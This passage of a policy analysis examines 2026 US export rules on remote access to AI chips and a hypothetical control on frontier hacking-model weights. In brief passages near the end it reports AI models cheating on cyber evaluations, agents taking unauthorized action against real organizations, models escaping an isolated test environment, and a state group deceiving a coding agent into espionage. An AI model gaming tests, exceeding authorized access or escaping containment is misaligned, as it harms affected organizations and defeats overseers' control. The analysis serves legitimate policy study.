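If two unrelated Shanghai companies each rent 400 H100s in Osaka, neither exceeds the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million units. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether to add their compute together. The section refers to "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would add it together.

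An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between sites that work as one system. BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers." These share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, even if their only connection is digital. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold with each provider, even though its total would be almost three times the permitted capacity.

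### Checks on customers and their customers

Suppose a server maker in Texas wants to sell to the Osaka data center. It has to find out who rents the center's chips. Under a note to section 744.24, this means obtaining information about the center's customer checks and being ready to give that information to BIS. Those checks should show whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still lists Cambodia in D:5, although BIS removed it in February, so BIS's own list is the safer source.

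BIS asks for ownership records that go further than the headquarters test because a Chinese company might otherwise avoid the rule through a restructuring or spinoff. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Singaporean company, the data center should know about the stake, but the stake alone probably does not make the investor the ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement as covering companies that Chinese persons own or control, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the note as widening the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. But BIS refers only to headquarters and the ultimate parent when it sets out the license requirement, and it mentions ownership and control only as something to check. BIS therefore needs to clarify how much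 control counts.

The checks also have to cover what customers do for others. BIS explains that capacity is "for" a restricted company if the data center's customer trains a model for that company, helps train one, or provides models to it. If a South Korean AI company rents 2,000 H100s in Osaka to train a model for a client in Beijing, the supply needs a license even though neither the data center nor its customer is Chinese. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to need new contract terms to ask about such clients. It is harder to say how much capacity counts if the Korean company runs one model for clients around the world and a tenth of them are Chinese.

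If the data center does not provide enough information, the Texas company must treat this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the company knows about a restricted use, unless the company resolves the red flag before shipping. A seller using ACE can also be liable for ignoring warning signs, but section 744.24 specifically makes a missing answer count against the seller. A data center could still deceive a careful supplier with convincing but false answers.

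A supplier that ships without a license must also give the recipient a notice explaining when a later change of use will require one. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the supplier must keep a record of the notice. If the Osaka center later raises the Shanghai company's allocation from 750 H100s to 760, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, although the chips do not move. The center then needs its own license, even if it bought the chips before the rule existed.

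Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Filing an application by then is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume," although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold.

BIS reviews license applications case by case and allows no license exceptions unless it provides otherwise. It excludes computing used only for "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Under this exclusion, a Chinese online shop could rent 2,000 H100s to recommend shoes, but not to run a chatbot that discusses shoes, because the chatbot generates new text. Cyber defense has no similar exclusion.

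### A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent

Suppose a private software company in Singapore has an ultimate parent headquartered in Shenzhen. It wants 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s in Osaka and an American penetration-testing tool that contains no encryption.

ACE can cover the tool because the company is in Singapore, which is in neither group D nor group E. The seller would still have to make ACE's usual checks for government ties, reexport and misuse. A Chinese parent does not by itself rule out the sale. But if the company were a utility, such as a telephone operator, an indirect Chinese state stake of 25 percent might make it a Chinese government end user.

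Section 744.24 requires a license to supply the chips because 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold and the company's ultimate parent is in China. The requirement applies whether the parent is private or state-owned. If the company rented only 500 H100s, the section would not apply, as long as the center did not have to add other restricted customers' capacity to that total.

The table compares this company with three others, assuming that nobody expects misuse, each customer uses the chips for itself, and no other restriction applies.

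| Customer | Hacking tool under ACE | Supplying 1,000 H100s in Osaka for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Private Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen | No license | License |
| Shanghai branch of a German engineering company | License | No license |
| Bank headquartered in Shanghai | No license | License |
| Saudi interior ministry | License | No license |

The two rules produce opposite results in all four cases. ACE restricts the German branch because of its location and the Saudi ministry because it is a government body in group D. Neither fact matters under section 744.24, which also gives banks no special treatment.

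The difference partly reflects what BIS was worried about. A bank has a clear reason to test its own network, and BIS was willing to let it have a tool to do so. With the chip rule, BIS worried that people could use large amounts of computing power to train or run models useful for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. Because a trained model can be passed to someone else, knowing that a Chinese company is privately owned gives limited reassurance.

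It can also be easier to establish where a company is headquartered than whether someone is acting for a government. But the test is crude because it applies equally to a Chinese defense contractor and a Chinese hospital chain training a model to read X-rays, although BIS can distinguish between them when it reviews their applications.

If the data center were in Singapore instead of Osaka, a separate part of the rule would also apply. BIS now requires a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the recipient will use them. It exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates with an exception for preapproved entities, similar to the terms BIS set there in July.

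### The dispute over BIS's authority

The June order on Anthropic's models treated access to a hosted model as an export. Section 744.24 has a firmer legal basis for chips shipped abroad, because they are physical goods that cross a border. BIS already restricts many exports based on how the recipient will use them.

BIS has a weaker case when the chips are already in the data center and only the customer changes. It can cite the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. But WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service provided by foreign companies, which BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing had treated as outside the EAR.

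The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

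BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute. That inference is reasonable but not proof, since an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. Opponents can still argue that BIS used a regulation to claim a power that Congress had not yet agreed to give it.

BIS's interpretation of the 2023 control is even more open to challenge. BIS says the control was never limited to the companies that received or directly used the chips, and it urges violators to disclose their violations. A data center that rented most of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2024 might therefore have broken the law without knowing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice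 about computing services would have a good argument against penalties.

BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027 and could revise the rule afterward. Changes may also depend on the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which BIS credited with the drafting in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Holland & Knight's 1 December account gives the same threshold and headquarters test as the published rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported on 27 November that President Trump had also discussed possible limits on American companies' data centers abroad, but it was unclear what policy might follow.

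### Chips and computing capacity, not model weights

Section 744.24 covers chips, servers, and associated software and technology. It does not cover model weights, and the same rule removed the 2025 control on those. An American developer could therefore send a closed model's weights to the Singapore company without a license under section 744.24, though other restrictions might apply.

The company would also need much less computing to run the model than to train it. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the 12 million threshold. If the model fit on one such server, the company could rent enough H100s to run 94 copies at once and stay below the threshold. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to train its own exploit-writing model, but would do little to stop it from running one whose weights it already had.

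## What an ACE-style rule would do with model weights

Neither the June order nor the November chip rule left a standing US control on closed model weights. BIS could create one with the same structure as ACE. It has not proposed this, so the rule examined here is hypothetical.

Suppose BIS puts the closed weights of strong hacking models on the control list and requires a license to send them anywhere except Canada. Suppose it also writes an exception with the same restrictions as ACE, as listed in the eCFR, and treats weights like the Category 4 hacking tools. A developer would ask ACE's four questions about the destination, government ties, the buyer's location and misuse. If the answers allowed it, the developer could send the weights without applying to BIS for a license.

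Developers of closed models usually keep the weights to themselves, but customers can have good reasons to want a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that a privately hosted model returns no data to the provider, and that the provider cannot change or retire it. The June order added another reason, because an allied government with its own copy of Mythos 5 could have kept using it when Anthropic switched off the hosted version. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense and that a state relying on foreign providers can lose that access within days. One remedy it proposes is "sovereignty at the level of inference," which means controlling the machines that run the model.

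### Six transfers under three rules

The table covers a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and meets the hypothetical rule's definition of a strong hacking model. It treats weights as technology, as the 2025 rule did, and includes only cases where nobody expects misuse and no other restriction applies. The 2025 column follows the rule as BIS wrote it, although BIS never enforced it. The last column applies the original June order to a copy of the weights.

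| Transfer | Hypothetical ACE-style rule | 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a bank in Germany | No license | No license if storage is secure | License |
| To a private security firm in China | License, except for disclosure or incident response | License, with denial presumed | License |
| To a Saudi telephone company, 60 percent state-owned | License | License, with denial presumed | License |
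| To a national incident response team | No license in Germany, or for incident work in Israel and Taiwan; license in Jordan | No license in Germany and Taiwan if storage is secure; license in Israel and Jordan, with denial presumed | License |
| To a Chinese engineer on a US developer's staff in San Francisco | No license, unless acting for China's government | No license for permanent employees | License |
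| To everyone, by posting the weights online | No license | No license | Unclear |

The German bank could receive the weights under the ACE-style rule because Germany is in neither group D nor group E. The developer would not have to ask how well the bank protects its computers. Perkins Coie explains that the 2025 rule required the exporter to ensure first that the weights would be stored in a facility with specified security measures. The June order treated the bank like any other foreign person.

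If the bank were in Shanghai, the ACE-style rule would still treat it as a favored recipient, so the developer could send a frontier hacking model to a state-owned Chinese bank without a license. Few officials could accept that result, but BIS could avoid it by treating weights like nationwide surveillance systems, for which ACE gives banks and hospitals in D:1 and D:5 countries no favored treatment.

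A private security firm in China would need a license under all three rules if it wanted to use the model to improve its own defenses. But if BIS copied ACE's relief for disclosure and incident response word for word, the firm might be able to obtain the whole model without one because it was responding to a single attack.

The Saudi telephone company also needs a license in every column, but its ownership matters only under the ACE-style rule. If the state held 20 percent, that rule would usually not require a license once the developer had traced the shares, but the 2025 rule and the June order still would.

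The results for response teams depend on the country. Israel and Taiwan get the same narrow relief under ACE, but the 2025 rule counted Taiwan, but not Israel, among the closest partners. Jordan's team would need a license under all three rules, even during an attack on Jordanian hospitals.

The Chinese engineer could work with the weights under the ACE-style rule because ACE generally allows deemed exports, but an Iranian colleague would need a license because ACE excludes nationals of E:1 and E:2 countries. The June order applied to both. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born and concludes that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. The figure probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents,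 whom the EAR do not treat as foreign persons. Even so, a developer could lose people it needs to make the model safer.

Neither the ACE-style rule nor the 2025 rule would cover openly published weights, even though publication is the widest possible transfer. It is less clear whether the June order would have covered publication. The order forbade releasing the weights to foreign persons without a license, and posting them would have released them to every foreign person, but the regulations on which the order relied exclude published technology.

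The six cases don't cover many ordinary businesses, so the ACE-style rule would be much more permissive than the 2025 rule for private companies outside the closest US allies. For example, a private software company in India or Brazil could receive the weights under the ACE-style rule, while BIS would have presumed denial under the 2025 rule.

### Which models the rule would cover

An essay in Tech Policy Press raised the question of whether the export in the June case was the weights, running the model, or the model's abilities. The hypothetical rule would control weights, but BIS would still have to specify which ones, as it did for hacking tools.

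The existing entries would not be enough to control model weights. A general-purpose model that can also tutor children is not "specially designed" for the hacking tasks in ECCN 4D004. A version trained mainly to write exploits comes closer to that description, but BIS has not said whether the entry would cover it.

Training compute would be the simplest replacement, but a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss strong models that developers trained with far less.

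BIS could instead use each developer's own risk ratings. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. Under its safety policy, Anthropic assesses the misuse risk of specific cyber abilities when deciding on access limits, according to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers. These ratings exist before a model's release and draw on tests that outsiders may be unable to run.

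If the rule relied on companies' own ratings of their models, BIS would be letting them set the criteria for which models are controlled. A developer that rated its model candidly would need licenses, while a competitor with a looser scale would not, and either could change its rating policy. BIS already relies on exporters to classify their own products, but they use definitions that BIS wrote. Company ratings would work better if BIS set one scale for everyone and penalized false ratings.

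A definition based on measured cyber performance would match the government's concern most directly. AISI's test "The Last Ones" shows how such a definition might work. It simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

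| Model | Weights | When released or tested in 2026 | Attempts that finished | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | By May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June | None | 11 |
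| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models at the time of the Kimi K3 test | Closed | July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

These results separate models that general benchmarks might rank much closer together. They also show how quickly a fixed boundary would become outdated. No model had finished the range before April, but by July four publicly released closed models and one Chinese model had. An entry covering every model able to finish it would by then have included models that BIS could no longer keep from anyone.

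The range is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It contains deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The joint assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. That is a serious ability, but well short of breaking into the network of a bank with a good security team.

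Ten attempts are too few to decide a legal question. Suppose the entry covered any model that finished in at least three of ten attempts. It would miss a model with a true success rate of 30 percent about 38 percent of the time, and would cover one with a true rate of 20 percent about 32 percent of the time. More runs would remove much of this error at little cost. AISI estimated that a run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500.

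The computing budget for each attempt, measured in tokens, is harder to set. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with a limit below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of tasks the best models could reliably complete from about two hours of expert work to 14. A developer that wanted a low score could choose a small budget, so BIS would have to set the budget itself and raise it as computing became cheaper.

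AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone would have to review what a model did before relying on its score.

### Testing before export

Developers could run the tests themselves, but a company would benefit from a result that let it export. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could check a sample or test every model near the boundary. The National Security Agency's classified tests under the June executive order would be hard to combine with ordinary export rules, because a company cannot classify its own product for export using a test it is not allowed to see.

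The test would have to come before the first transfer of weights, since nobody can take back the file afterward. A preliminary check by then seems feasible. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, before its developer's planned date for publishing the weights. But they ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

One test would not be enough for a model that keeps changing. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same product name, and the earlier one finished three of ten attempts while the later one finished six of ten. BIS could require another test after significant further training, but it would have to define "significant." If a customer trained its copy to write better exploits, the developer might never know that a new test was due.

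Testers should switch off every safeguard that the recipient could remove. A developer's classifiers run alongside the model and do not come with the weights. Developers also train some models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse that training easily. Testing with either safeguard on would make the model look safer than it would be in the recipient's hands. UK AISI and CAISI disabled system-level safeguards on the US models in their comparison, which is the right starting point for a control on weights.

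Such tests are dangerous. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers. It found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. BIS would need to rely on a few well-protected testers, which would make it harder for a smaller company to classify its own model.

### The case for considering the recipient

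Even a perfect test of a model's hacking skill would not show which users are attackers. A model that finds a flaw in hospital software can help the hospital patch it or a criminal exploit it. A rule based only on the model's capabilities would have to restrict both users or neither. Most people who want a capable model have no interest in attacking anyone, so restricting everyone would mostly burden harmless users.

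*Asymmetry by Design* makes this case in more detail than the other published proposals considered here. It warns of an "offensive overhang," in which attackers use AI while cautious developers withhold similar abilities from defenders. It recommends that developers consider what a model can do, how securely each defender can use it, and how important that defender is to others.

The report sets out three approaches:

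- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk abilities, can include publishing the weights and paying companies to build defensive products.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk abilities, gives selected defenders access with identity checks and monitoring.
- **Deny by Default**, for the highest-risk abilities, admits only a few users after rigorous vetting.

Under ACE, a hospital qualifies because of the kind of institution it is, but *Asymmetry by Design* proposes also checking whether it has the staff and security to handle the model. A hospital that failed that test might still get a safer product or help from a company that passed.

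The proposal mainly addresses developers' decisions about access to their models, and applying it to exports of weights would extend it. In its example for the highest-risk models, the operator, which could be a government, would keep the model instead of sending out copies and use it to test other organizations' defenses. The report calls this service "nation-state attack emulation."

Other proposals focus on defining the model. The temporary 0Y521 listing suggested by Mayer Brown would give developers a common standard but would not by itself distinguish between recipients. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, has described a bill that would give BIS authority to control exports of covered AI systems. Such a law could authorize an ACE-style rule, but BIS would still have to decide which recipients could receive which systems.

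### When the recipient has a copy

Recipient tests work better for hosted access than for weights because a provider can monitor a customer and close the account. A developer that transfers weights can't revoke access later, so its judgment of the recipient has to stay correct for as long as the copy exists.

ACE has the same weakness with hacking tools, which buyers can also copy, but a copied model can do more. A penetration-testing tool performs a fairly fixed set of tasks and may become less useful as companies patch the flaws it exploits, while a model can search for new flaws, write code to exploit them and help its user improve the original tool. If an employee of an approved bank sells a copy of the model to a criminal group, the group can keep using it against targets that nobody considered when the developer approved the bank.

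Weights downloaded for one purpose can also be used for others. An engineering firm in Munich might obtain weights to check its own software and later use them to attack a competitor. ACE's limit on unauthorized use would not cover a change of plan after the export, and the developer would receive no requests that it could block.

The firm could also remove the model's safeguards, which is a particular problem for rules based on product names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suited different users only as hosted products. A rule would have to treat their weights the same way, because the recipient of Fable 5's weights would not also receive the classifiers that distinguished it from Mythos 5.

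ACE is also poorly suited to stopping criminals, because its strictest limits apply to governments and to private users in a limited group of countries. A ransomware gang's front company in Mexico would be a private user outside Country Group D. An ACE-style rule would let a developer send it model weights unless the developer knew or had reason to know about the planned attacks.

This gap matters more for models than it did for the tools BIS listed in 2021. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in early 2026. They argue that fairly unskilled people can now rent abilities that once required an experienced team. They also describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group deceived Anthropic's coding agent by presenting its espionage as defensive testing. The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a few. People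 who can deceive a model this way can probably also deceive an export compliance officer.

Recipient tests would not apply to weights that the developer publishes, because published material is excluded from the export rules. BIS could create an exception to that exclusion, as it did for some encryption software. But the developer would then need approval to publish at all, since BIS could not let a German hospital use a public download page while keeping everyone else out. The exception would also leave models that foreign companies publish abroad largely unaffected.

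### Conditions on the recipient's security

BIS could reduce the risk of theft by requiring recipients to protect the file, as the 2025 rule's exception for weights did. The German bank could keep the model in a data center that met the standard, even if its own offices did not. The rule could require the operator to log access, vet staff and report any sign of theft. BIS or an independent auditor could inspect the site before the developer sent the file.

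Security conditions would work best against outside thieves and careless employees. They would help much less if the recipient decided to misuse the model or if its government ordered it to hand over a copy. China's rule on reporting software flaws shows why private ownership does not rule out such an order. Security conditions should therefore supplement checks on the recipient, not replace them.

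Good security can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the incident mainly as a failure of containment and argue that any organization can learn to contain models properly. They may be right, but it is not reassuring that one of the best-resourced AI companies failed to do so.

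Strict security conditions would exclude many of the defenders that ACE favors. A small hospital is unlikely to run a facility that can protect a frontier model from an intelligence service. It could pay a certified operator to run the model, but it would then be in much the same position as a customer with hosted access. If BIS relied more on security conditions, fewer organizations would have a practical reason to receive the weights themselves.

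### Why a model is not a vulnerability report

An incident responder might argue that BIS should exempt the model because BIS already exempts what people share to fix a flaw. By that reasoning, if a researcher can send a router company an unpublished method for exploiting its product, the researcher should also be able to send the model that found the method.

The exemption in Note 1 is tied to a particular vulnerability or incident. A report about a flaw in one router helps its maker fix that router, and the report becomes less useful to attackers as customers install the patch. The model that found the flaw can also find flaws in other companies' products, so sending its weights would give the router maker far more than it needs for the repair.

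ACE's separate relief for tools is harder to confine. It can cover a hacking tool sent to a private company in China that needs it to test a patch. A lawyer could argue that a model used for the same test also qualifies. If BIS copied this provision, it should exclude weights or limit the relief to findings and narrower tools.

Most defenders could still get the practical benefit without receiving the weights. The researcher could run the model in the United States, send the company her findings, and test the patch once the company had written it.

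The arrangement would work less well if the model needed the company's private source code, which a manufacturer in Hangzhou or Munich might refuse to give to an American researcher. Hosted scanning has the same problem. Sending the weights would let the company keep its code private, so the narrower exemption would leave some flaws unfixed. Even so, an incident-response exemption that put a permanent copy of a frontier hacking model in a D:1 country would be difficult to defend.

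### How much delay a control could buy

Even a well-enforced control on closed weights would lose much of its value once an open model could do the same work. AISI compared two leading Chinese open models with closed models and estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Its tests of models from most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 tests of separate hacking skills. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there are fewer simulated networks than individual tests.

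Kimi K3's later result is broadly consistent with that estimate. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6, a closed model released about five months earlier. Moonshot AI later published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed. But Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at writing exploits. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, it never got its own code to run on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

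Four to seven months is closer to an upper limit on the delay than a prediction. A license requirement adds no delay if the developer would have kept its weights private anyway. It also adds none if a spy steals the weights, unless it came with security conditions that would have stopped the theft. The control delays only people who would otherwise have obtained the closed weights lawfully or through a recipient of a lawful copy. Some of them might have hosted access to the same model in the meantime.

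Administrative delays could use up much of the window. If testing and listing a model took three months after its release, during which the developer could export it freely, at most one to four months would remain. A standing definition and a test before release would avoid this delay. BIS could also remove a model from the list once an open model matched its cyber performance. BIS planned something similar in 2025, but based the comparison on general benchmarks. If it used a cyber test and the lag that AISI measured held, most models would stay controlled for only a few months.

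A lag of a few months could still be valuable. AISI describes it as "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The flaws that Project Glasswing's members found show how much defenders can do with early access. An export control that denied defenders access would waste that time. This is a strong argument for distinguishing between recipients, but a weaker one for sending them weights, because Glasswing's members worked without having the weights.

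James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, doubts that denying access achieves much. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to those of the United States and that China has announced programs with effects similar to those of Mythos. If so, a control would do little to slow the most capable foreign governments. Chinese government announcements are weak evidence of performance, though, and a control might still delay criminals and less capable states.

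Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that controls push customers toward open Chinese models, noting that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as available without borders. The order may have affected the timing and the advertising, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier. An ACE-style rule would probably drive away fewer customers than the June order, since private companies in most countries could still obtain the weights without a license. But this would also give an adversary many more places to obtain a copy.

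The lag could also change. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match those improvements between August and November 2026. AISI had announced no such result on its blog by late October.
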